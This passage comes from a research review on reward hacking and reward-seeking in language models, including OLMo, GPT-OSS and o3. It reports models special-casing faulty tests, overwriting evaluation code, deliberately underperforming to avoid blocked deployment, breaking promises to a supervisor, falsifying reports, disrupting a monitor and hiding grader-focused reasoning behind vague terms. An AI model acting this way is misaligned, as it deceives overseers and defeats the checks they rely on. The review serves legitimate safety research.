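Chen and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the calculation. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards. Training without clipping later became unstable. A smaller Qwen model, which may also have memorised problems, did not improve as much, so memorisation alone doesn't guarantee a gain. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen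 MATH-500, so the Llama result does not show that a model can gain without memorisation.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it used newly generated arithmetic problems. It compared two saved versions of the same model, OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of main pretraining, on nearly 3.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The other had also gone through a stage called mid-training, on 5 billion more tokens from a more carefully chosen mixture of text.

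The researchers had each version write a set of answers and assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both versions on each set, using exactly the same answers and rewards, and repeated this 16 times:

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining version | Pretraining version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
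| Pretraining version | Mid-training version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training version | Pretraining version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training version | Mid-training version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Nobody could have predicted these results from all the answers and rewards in the training run without also knowing which version was being trained. Clipping, memorised test problems and the model's accuracy in the sampled answers do not readily explain the difference. Mao and colleagues think that the mid-training version already had a latent ability to do arithmetic, and that random updates sometimes made that ability easier to use.

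Prompts mattered too. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens and again assigned random rewards. When they kept an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, no run raised accuracy above 23%.

Mao and colleagues then trained versions from different points in OLMo-2's development. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. By the end, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Just after mid-training began, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points on average. A version's accuracy before this training did not reliably predict how much it could learn. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same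 correct rewards.

The gains from random rewards were unreliable, however. Across the twelve mid-training versions tested, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. The 26.8-point average came mostly from four of eight runs. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just have found a more reliable way to produce answers it could already work out.

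The rival explanations are partly compatible. Memorisation and low baselines probably account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. They don't explain OLMo-2's gains on new problems, for which latent ability is the best current explanation. In either case, a random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so most of what the model appeared to learn must have come from its earlier training and the prompts.

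### Learning to hack from honest answers

Training can also teach a model to hack even when the reward is perfectly accurate about the final answer. In 2025 a team mentored by Turner tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each task was to write a short program and came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass them all only by adding a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

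The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the faulty one. It hacked in 28% of its attempts.
2. They sampled ten attempts at each problem and kept only honest solutions, using another language model as a judge and then checking by hand.
3. They removed the instruction that encouraged hacking, leaving an ordinary request for a program.
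4. They fine-tuned the model to produce the honest solutions, along with the reasoning that preceded them, in response to this ordinary request.

Afterwards the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, although every final program in its training had been honest. It hacked nearly as often as a model given standard training on only hacks. When the researchers kept the original instruction while training on honest solutions, hacking became less common.

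The reasoning seems to have made the difference. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples, included a stated intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one of them was wrong in 20%. Some examples discussed a special case before giving a correct program. Such thoughts were a natural response to the original instruction, but training without that instruction taught the model to think about passing faulty tests without being asked.

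The effect depended on the starting model. When the team trained other OpenAI models on the same examples, hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. Still, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it in every model. The transfer between models suggests that the effect came partly from the content of the examples, not only from a hidden statistical trace specific to GPT-4o-mini.

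Turner considered the result a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. One reader replied that the experiment tests a narrower claim. The model learned to produce text that included the reasoning, so it is not surprising that similar reasoning became more common. Turner's theory also covers computations inside the network, which can change even when they never appear in the text. Testing for such changes would require a different experiment, and several readers suggested training on the programs without the reasoning.

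Readers also questioned the comparison with training on hacks, because its prompts asked for hacks and so may have taught the model to hack only on request. Others wondered whether the filtered training set still contained some hacks. The set had only 146 examples, and the researchers found and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version that didn't need a judge.

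The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, which resembles a single round of reinforcement learning with a perfect grader. The team did not think this mechanism explains why current frontier models hack. Still, the experiment shows that a designer who checks only the final answers can miss part of what training reinforces. Unlike in the cases of goal misgeneralisation in the previous section, the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems.

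### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

If removing a permissive instruction before training can increase hacking, adding one might reduce it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) proposes generating answers with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, scoring them as usual, and then training on them as if the prompt had allowed it. For example, a model might write a program after being told never to write special cases for tests, then learn to give the same program when the prompt permits them.

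The method left the reward uncorrected but still reduced several kinds of misbehaviour that it encouraged, including flattering users, overwriting the code that evaluates a program, and writing special cases for faulty tests. In earlier experiments by the same team, the contrast between the prompts mattered. Using the same prompt to generate answers and to train on them increased gaming in a chat task, even when the prompt discouraged gaming. A general invitation to game the evaluation worked better as a training prompt than a description of the particular trick, so a developer may not need to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

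Recontextualised training made some models slightly worse at following instructions, and its success is sometimes hard to interpret. In a test on deception, the researchers later found that random training prompts worked about as well as ones that asked for lies. The mismatch between prompts had caused the algorithm to skip many of the updates, which could explain the benefit. They have since changed how they apply the method. When the reward came from a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualised training reduced it only to 6.0%.

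Inoculation prompting, an earlier and simpler method, means asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. A rough calculation shows one way it could work. Suppose a model hacks 1% of the time under a neutral prompt and 60% of the time when asked to, and training continues until it hacks in 95% of attempts. Training with the neutral prompt raises hacking under that prompt from 1% to 95%. Training with the request raises hacking from 60% to 95%, which multiplies the odds by only about 13. If training with the request also multiplies the odds under the neutral prompt by 13, hacking there rises from 1% to about 11%.

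The example assumes that training stops at the same hack rate in both cases. If training continued longer, the difference could shrink. The example also assumes that the change carries over evenly between prompts, but whether it does depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on one set of exploits and tested them on others. After fine-tuning, Qwen models hacked much more often only when asked to, whereas OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

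### Whether hacking leads to other misbehaviour

In the examples so far, the unwanted behaviour was much the same as what training encouraged, but a model may also generalise more broadly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that some began giving malicious advice and saying that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

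MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that learning to hack could have the same result. They told a model about ways to hack its coding tasks, either in the prompt or in documents added to its training, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production systems. After the model learned to hack, it misbehaved across all their evaluations, for example by cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging work and pretending to share its developers' aims. Preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training and using inoculation prompts all reduced this misbehavior.

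Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with models and tools that anyone can use. Golechha, Black and Bloom (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, March 2026) trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on competitive programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and other documents that described the loopholes.

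At most penalty settings, all four models learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes. After training on the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. So whether the same reward function led to hacking depended on the model and how it had learned about the loopholes.

Misalignment was much less consistent. With the loopholes in the prompt, the most misaligned models showed misaligned behaviour at an average rate of 4% to 6.4% across the evaluations. With the documents, the average ranged from 5.7% to 12.8% for the models that hacked. Much of this came from one evaluation in which a model could frame a colleague. One version of the smaller Olmo did so 65% of the time but scored 5.5% or less on each of the others.

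Some of the misalignment may not have come from hacking. The larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS became more misaligned after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not see this effect. The smaller Olmo also became slightly more misaligned when the researchers trained it with the loopholes closed, which makes its high score harder to attribute to hacking.

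The penalty for moving away from the starting model may have changed how the models reasoned. According to the formula at the start of this section, training with β = 0.02 would multiply the probability of a hack by e⁵⁰, so it is not surprising that this penalty usually failed to prevent hacking. But Olmo models trained with it more often wrote out reasoning about an honest solution and then hacked anyway. Those trained without it were more open about the hack in their reasoning and showed more misalignment. Golechha and colleagues tested too few runs to be sure that the penalty caused these differences.

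*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) found almost no broad misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov trained the larger GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on varied coding tasks that could be hacked in many ways. Both models found the loopholes without being told about them in advance and learned to hack reliably. They also hacked more often in some new tasks. But their misalignment scores stayed near zero on the evaluations that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except on one test in which Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training.

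### Why the results differ

Yudelson and Ivanov produced emergent misalignment in GPT-OSS and Kimi by fine-tuning both models on bad examples, as Betley and colleagues had done. Because both models can become broadly misaligned, Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that the choice of model is the main reason for their result.

The choice of model may still matter more than this suggests. The larger GPT-OSS was also in the UK study, where it showed little increase in misalignment after learning to hack from prompts. When the researchers combined the prompts with the documents, its misalignment score fell. The two studies therefore largely agree on this model, and the higher scores in the UK study came mostly from Olmo. A model's response to imitation may also poorly predict its response to reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own attempts.

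Golechha and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's models may associate hacking more strongly with wrongdoing, or have a more definite sense of their own character. A model that sees hacking as something a bad AI would do might conclude from its own hacking that it is a bad AI. This explanation fits the stronger results at Anthropic, but the researchers had not tested it. They propose adding texts about AI safety to a model's training, or training its character first, to see whether misalignment becomes more common.

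Another possibility is that the models need to have heard of reward hacking as a recognised type of misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues and the UK researchers both described the hacks to their models, through documents or prompts, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov let the models discover them. This explanation fits the overall pattern best of those proposed. The documents cannot be essential, because both earlier teams found some misalignment with prompts alone, but the prompts may have had a similar effect.

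Yudelson and Ivanov told their models that hacking was a sign of a broken, misaligned AI. The models briefly hacked less and then resumed, without becoming more misaligned in other ways. This counts somewhat against the explanation, but the warning came after the models had already learned to hack and lasted only about 50 training steps in the reported test. The models never mentioned the warning in the reasoning the researchers read. A better test would include the warning from the start of training.

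Researchers have also made opposite predictions about how the variety of hacks affects misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suspected that their models had memorised three tricks, and that more varied hacks would teach a general tendency that was more likely to spread. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied hacks and found less misalignment. They considered whether varied hacks might teach a model separate tricks, while repeating a few tricks gives it a single identity as a cheater. But they think Anthropic's tasks were probably at least as varied as theirs, so variety alone is unlikely to explain the results in either direction.

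Differences in training and measurement also make the comparison harder. Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so such a penalty can't explain why they found so little misalignment, but they acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced more. The UK researchers dropped two of Anthropic's evaluations and used a stricter judge, because the original one sometimes mistook confused answers for malicious ones. They also found signs that one of their misaligned models behaved slightly better when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated.

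The evidence on inoculation prompts is similarly unsettled. The UK researchers trained the smaller Olmo with six different instructions about hacking, and it learned to hack under all six. The most misalignment appeared with prompts meant to prevent it, contrary to Anthropic's result. In a later exchange with a reader, one of the UK researchers agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much.

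Published results may also make emergent misalignment look more common than it is. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's work said they knew of several earlier attempts to produce it by rewarding hacks, all of which failed and went unpublished. If that is right, a flawed reward that teaches a model to hack will often teach it little else, and the Anthropic result depends on conditions that nobody has identified.

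## Whether language models come to pursue the reward itself

A model that has learned to hack its tests does not necessarily care about reward. It may have a narrow habit, such as setting difficult tests to be skipped, and apply it without considering how anyone will score the result. A model that cares about reward might never hack, because honest work often scores best. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reward hacking and reward-seeking separately. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

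Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to measure whether it pursues reward. Turner noted that a phrase like "to get higher reward" can have several meanings. A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. In tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of their attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

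### Reward tampering in 2024

The early evidence was about tampering, which is easier to recognise than a motive. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was clearly broken.

Turner concludes that such systems do not care about tampering with their reward, as he had predicted. Højmark and colleagues cite the same experiment to support two worries: that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize control of its reward, and that training against misbehaviour might change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its goals.

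The low rate is good evidence that this model had no strong tendency to tamper. It is weaker evidence about later models, which understand their own training better. Even a rate of about one in 4,000 matters in reinforcement learning, because a run of a million attempts would include about 240 cases of tampering, and training would strengthen the behaviour if it earned more reward. But Anthropic deliberately led the model towards tampering, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce even this much.

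### Reasoning about the grader in o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed a related change through part of a real training run. They studied o3 during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities, before it had any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", which for a language model means reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

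Metagaming became more common on both difficult engineering tasks and alignment tests. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage of training included no alignment tasks. On the engineering tasks, the share of attempts with this narrower suspicion stayed at zero.

Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In one test that pressured o3 to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same. Training seems to have made o3 more inclined to think about grading, but the model became little better at distinguishing tests from real use when researchers asked it to.

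Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments during this period, so if thinking about the grader helped o3 earn reward, it presumably did so mostly in other ways, such as by helping it work out what an acceptable answer had to include. Thinking more about the grader also did not make o3 behave consistently worse. In a test where it could misreport its answers to a safety board, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it began.

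The reasoning was sometimes hard to read. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers found these only by reading many examples. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for various things related to deception or testing. A search for the word "reward" would have missed much of this.

OpenAI's later training, which included safety training, had different effects on different tests:

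- In the test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.
- In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In a test where a high score would supposedly block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Misaligned actions, meaning deliberately poor answers, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

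Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the improvement in the first test meant that o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. They also looked at actual use, and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's programming assistant inside the company and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on metagaming.

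Anthropic has found signs of similar thoughts that models did not write down. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Most changes were superficial, such as dropping presentation habits that graders liked, and Anthropic saw no serious new misbehaviour.

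### Telling a model what the grader wants

A simple test of whether these thoughts affect behavior is to put the grader and the user in conflict. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a companion to the o3 study, gives the model a request for a number, with a tag suggesting that a number the user did not ask for would earn the reward. o3 followed the tag more often at the end of its ability-focused training than it had earlier in that training, and more often than the released version did.

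The model followed tags labelled "score" or "grade" as well as "reward", but not ones labelled "cost" or "loss", so it was not just obeying any stray text. It also worked out a tag written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is almost unreadable. Telling the model that following the tag would be misaligned, and that the developers did not want it, reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

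A tag in the prompt is still odd, so a capable model may guess that it is part of a test. It might then follow or ignore the tag because it thinks that is what the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to change what a model believed about its grader without mentioning the grader in the prompt.

### The contrastive method

Their method trains a model on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, that treat some false claim as true. For example, they might describe a grader that gives higher scores to Python programs with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, than to programs with ordinary loops. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on this, so the model being trained can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

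In the first version of their test, the researchers gave a model one such belief and checked whether its programs changed. This version failed on models they had trained to please a particular party. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. A model that cares only about users could similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

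They therefore gave each model two conflicting beliefs and compared it with a copy that received the reverse. In one copy, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the grader gap as

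gap = rate(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f)

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, and the rate is the share of the model's programs that contain it. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. An old habit of writing comprehensions would raise both rates and largely cancel out. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap.

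The rival could be users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The researchers included the law as something a programming model had little reason to care about. They also used two other style choices: whether a program uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it handles errors or stops when one occurs. Each belief had about 4,600 documents, so each copy trained on about 9,200. For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

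### Whether the method finds known aims

To check the method, the researchers made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger GPT-OSS model. For each version, they told the model to act on behalf of one party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership) and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party looked like its own aim, and trained it on the results.

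On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the aim of all three versions. When the documents set the grader against users, for example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions. The method was less successful with the version trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three harder sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to training, because gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and learned to please users less thoroughly than it learned the other aims. This explanation for the clearest failure in the validation is plausible, but the researchers did not fully test it.

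A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Averaged over the three rivals, the gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to hack, and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These figures fit Redwood Research's separate impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi.

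The documents did not mention editing test files or any other hack. A model with only a narrow habit of editing tests would have no reason to change its quotation marks to match a grader's reported preference. The results therefore suggest that training on hacks taught GPT-OSS something broader about satisfying graders. Learning this need not make a model malicious, since Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broad misalignment when they trained the same two starting models to hack.

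### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of o3 saved at successive points in its ability-focused training). They trained 36 new copies from each checkpoint to cover every combination of beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks.

On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party opposed it. Preferences between other parties changed much less, although the preference for users over European law probably rose slightly too. The change was therefore not mainly a general increase in deference to anyone the documents described.

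The increase was uneven, however. It was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but in a set of ethical dilemmas, the last checkpoint probably sided with the grader over users less often than the first one did. The researchers do not know why some tasks showed a weaker trend.

Quotation marks matter little to anyone, so they also tested honesty. In this experiment, the model cannot finish a programming task without a restricted editing tool. A supervisor will give it the necessary rights only if it promises never to use the tool. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

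| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. But its honesty is not very reassuring, since in that condition OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. In both conditions, the model followed the grader over its developer.

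With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that exposure to so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Comparing the two copies removes most of this effect, so the difference between them is a better measure than either rate alone. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

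### How reliable the measurement is

The most awkward result for Højmark and colleagues comes from a simpler version of their experiment, in which they stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of teaching them through documents. Both o3 checkpoints again favoured the grader, but the late checkpoint did not consistently favour it more than the early one did. When the conflict was between the grader and OpenAI's leadership and appeared in the user's message, the gap was 50 points for the early checkpoint and 48 for the late one. When the conflict was between the grader and users, the gap rose from 56 to 69. When the conflict appeared in other parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

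Five other prompt-based tests, some of which stated the grader's preference, were no more consistent. The early checkpoint seemed more reward-seeking in two, the late checkpoint in two, and they tied in the fifth.

The researchers think that the late checkpoint more often treats a stated conflict as a test, which makes its answers hard to interpret. It was also generally worse at following instructions in prompts, which would shrink its gaps. Both explanations are reasonable. But the researchers also give weight to the document method producing the increase they expected when the prompt method did not. This can't count in favour of the document method if we are trying to establish whether there was an increase. The results on Redwood Research's models are better support, because the researchers had not made those models.

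In some attempts at the programming tasks, o3 may also have followed the grader's supposed preferences because it remembered only those, without deciding to put the grader ahead of a rival. In its reasoning, it mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, which it hardly mentioned. When asked directly, though, every checkpoint could usually recall both preferences.

The researchers argue that what a model recalls partly reflects its aims. Their version of GPT-OSS whose aim was to please OpenAI's leadership correctly recalled European law's preference only 27% of the time after reading about both preferences. A copy that read only the documents about European law recalled it every time. So the model could learn the fact, but a competing fact about OpenAI's leadership interfered with recalling it. The argument is persuasive for that model, but it means the method measures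 attention and preference together.

Later checkpoints also recalled the documents more often, which could inflate the increase. To check, the researchers counted only attempts in which the model's reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, with at least 99.7% probability for each rival. But this left few attempts to compare. In the ten additional sets of tasks, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts qualified.

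They ruled out several other explanations more convincingly. The increase remained when they compared attempts with reasoning of similar length, and when they used percentages instead of log-odds. They also searched about 80,000 attempts for signs that a model suspected the documents were false, and found only one after checking the flagged cases, though they could only search for doubts the models had written down.

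The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training still comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers had to revise the documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, so a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that the documents did not work. They also compared only a few parties, and a model might respond more to something they left out, such as the rules OpenAI publishes for its models.

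*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a later study, gives another reason for caution about implanted beliefs. It reports that training a model on synthetic documents did not protect it from becoming misaligned when it learned to hack. The study did not repeat the o3 measurements, and the implanted beliefs in the o3 experiment clearly affected behaviour. But if such beliefs can be shallow, a small gap is weak evidence that a model does not care about its grader. Højmark and colleagues have released their documents, so others can try the method on different models.

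### Reward as an end or as a means

A model that reliably does what it thinks the grader rewards may pursue reward for its own sake, which researchers call terminal reward-seeking. It may instead pursue reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its aims or gaining influence later, which they call instrumental reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both, and a model of either type could produce every result in their experiments.

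The distinction affects what the model would do once a high score no longer helped it. Developers could in theory tell the two apart with the honest tests that Redwood Research proposed, in which they offer a model a high reward for misbehaving. But the model has to believe the offer, and it may reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it does.

O3 would have been particularly difficult to study. In a discussion of the toy environment, a researcher who worked on it explained that almost any mention of reward led o3 to reason at length about what the test was really for and what its designers wanted the model to think. That reasoning could support almost any interpretation of o3's motive.

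A reader thought the toy environment had already answered the question, because o3 followed the tag so openly that it revealed its misalignment for a trivial reward, which a model with long-term plans would avoid. The researcher replied that o3 often convinced itself that nobody would check, or that its developers wanted it to follow the tag. When told that a human would review its reasoning, it sometimes decided this was a bluff. A model with long-term plans might also judge, correctly, that its developers would not thoroughly retrain it over such a small offence.

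The reader's argument makes simple reward-seeking somewhat more likely, but the reply shows why it is not conclusive. In the earlier test, where a high score blocked deployment, the released o3 also sometimes answered badly on purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for its deployment were at least part of the reason. A model that cared only about getting answers marked correct would not do this. But o3 did it in only about one attempt in ten, and might have been guessing at what the test rewarded. The researcher in the discussion doubted that o3 could consistently pursue a hidden long-term goal.

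### What the results mean for the three views

The late o3 checkpoint gives some support to the view that a capable agent will pursue its reward. Cotra expected a model that understood its situation to work out what its raters would reward, even where that conflicted with honesty, and the checkpoint did something close to this. But it acted on its belief about the grader. Someone who had read o3's real reward function but did not know about the invented documents would not have predicted that one copy would break its promise in 87% of attempts and another in 9%.

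The same result is consistent with Turner's account of training. O3 had learned about graders before reinforcement learning began, and if thinking about them helped it earn reward, training would have strengthened those thoughts. The result is harder to reconcile with his expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive, but the experiments compare the grader with only a few other parties, so they don't show how it ranks among all of o3's motives.

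The selection view predicted reward-seeking as one of several motives that could earn high reward. The o3 and GPT-OSS results count against the idea that these models have only fixed habits, because a model with only fixed habits would not adopt a new style on learning that a grader preferred it. The results do not distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. They also do not test the claim in *Physics of RL* that more varied training favours reasoning about reward, because no one trained a version of o3 on fewer kinds of task for comparison. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to a general drive to perform well in training and tests. That seems a fair description of o3, since its behaviour varied so much between tasks.

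None of these results meets the conditions of Turner's first prediction, which concerns a model that chooses reward over completing its task. The 87% rate of promise-breaking is above his 70% threshold but measures a different choice. In the promise experiment, finishing the task also pleased the grader, and the model gave up honesty to do both. In the experiments on style, the model could finish its program whichever party it pleased.

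Turner also requires that a model interfere with the reward signal. o3 did not, because the supervisor it deceived did not assign its reward. The models that Redwood Research trained to hack come closer to meeting this requirement, because they edited the tests that determined whether they earned reward. But training had directly rewarded those edits, and Turner might class them as an unintended way to pass the tests.

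The toy environment is closest to the choice Turner described, since the model could not both do what the user asked and get the supposed reward. But it is a single artificial task, and the model could have read the tag as another instruction. A test that met his conditions would have to offer that choice in many realistic tasks, let the model change the reward signal directly, and use a model that had learned only from ordinary training.
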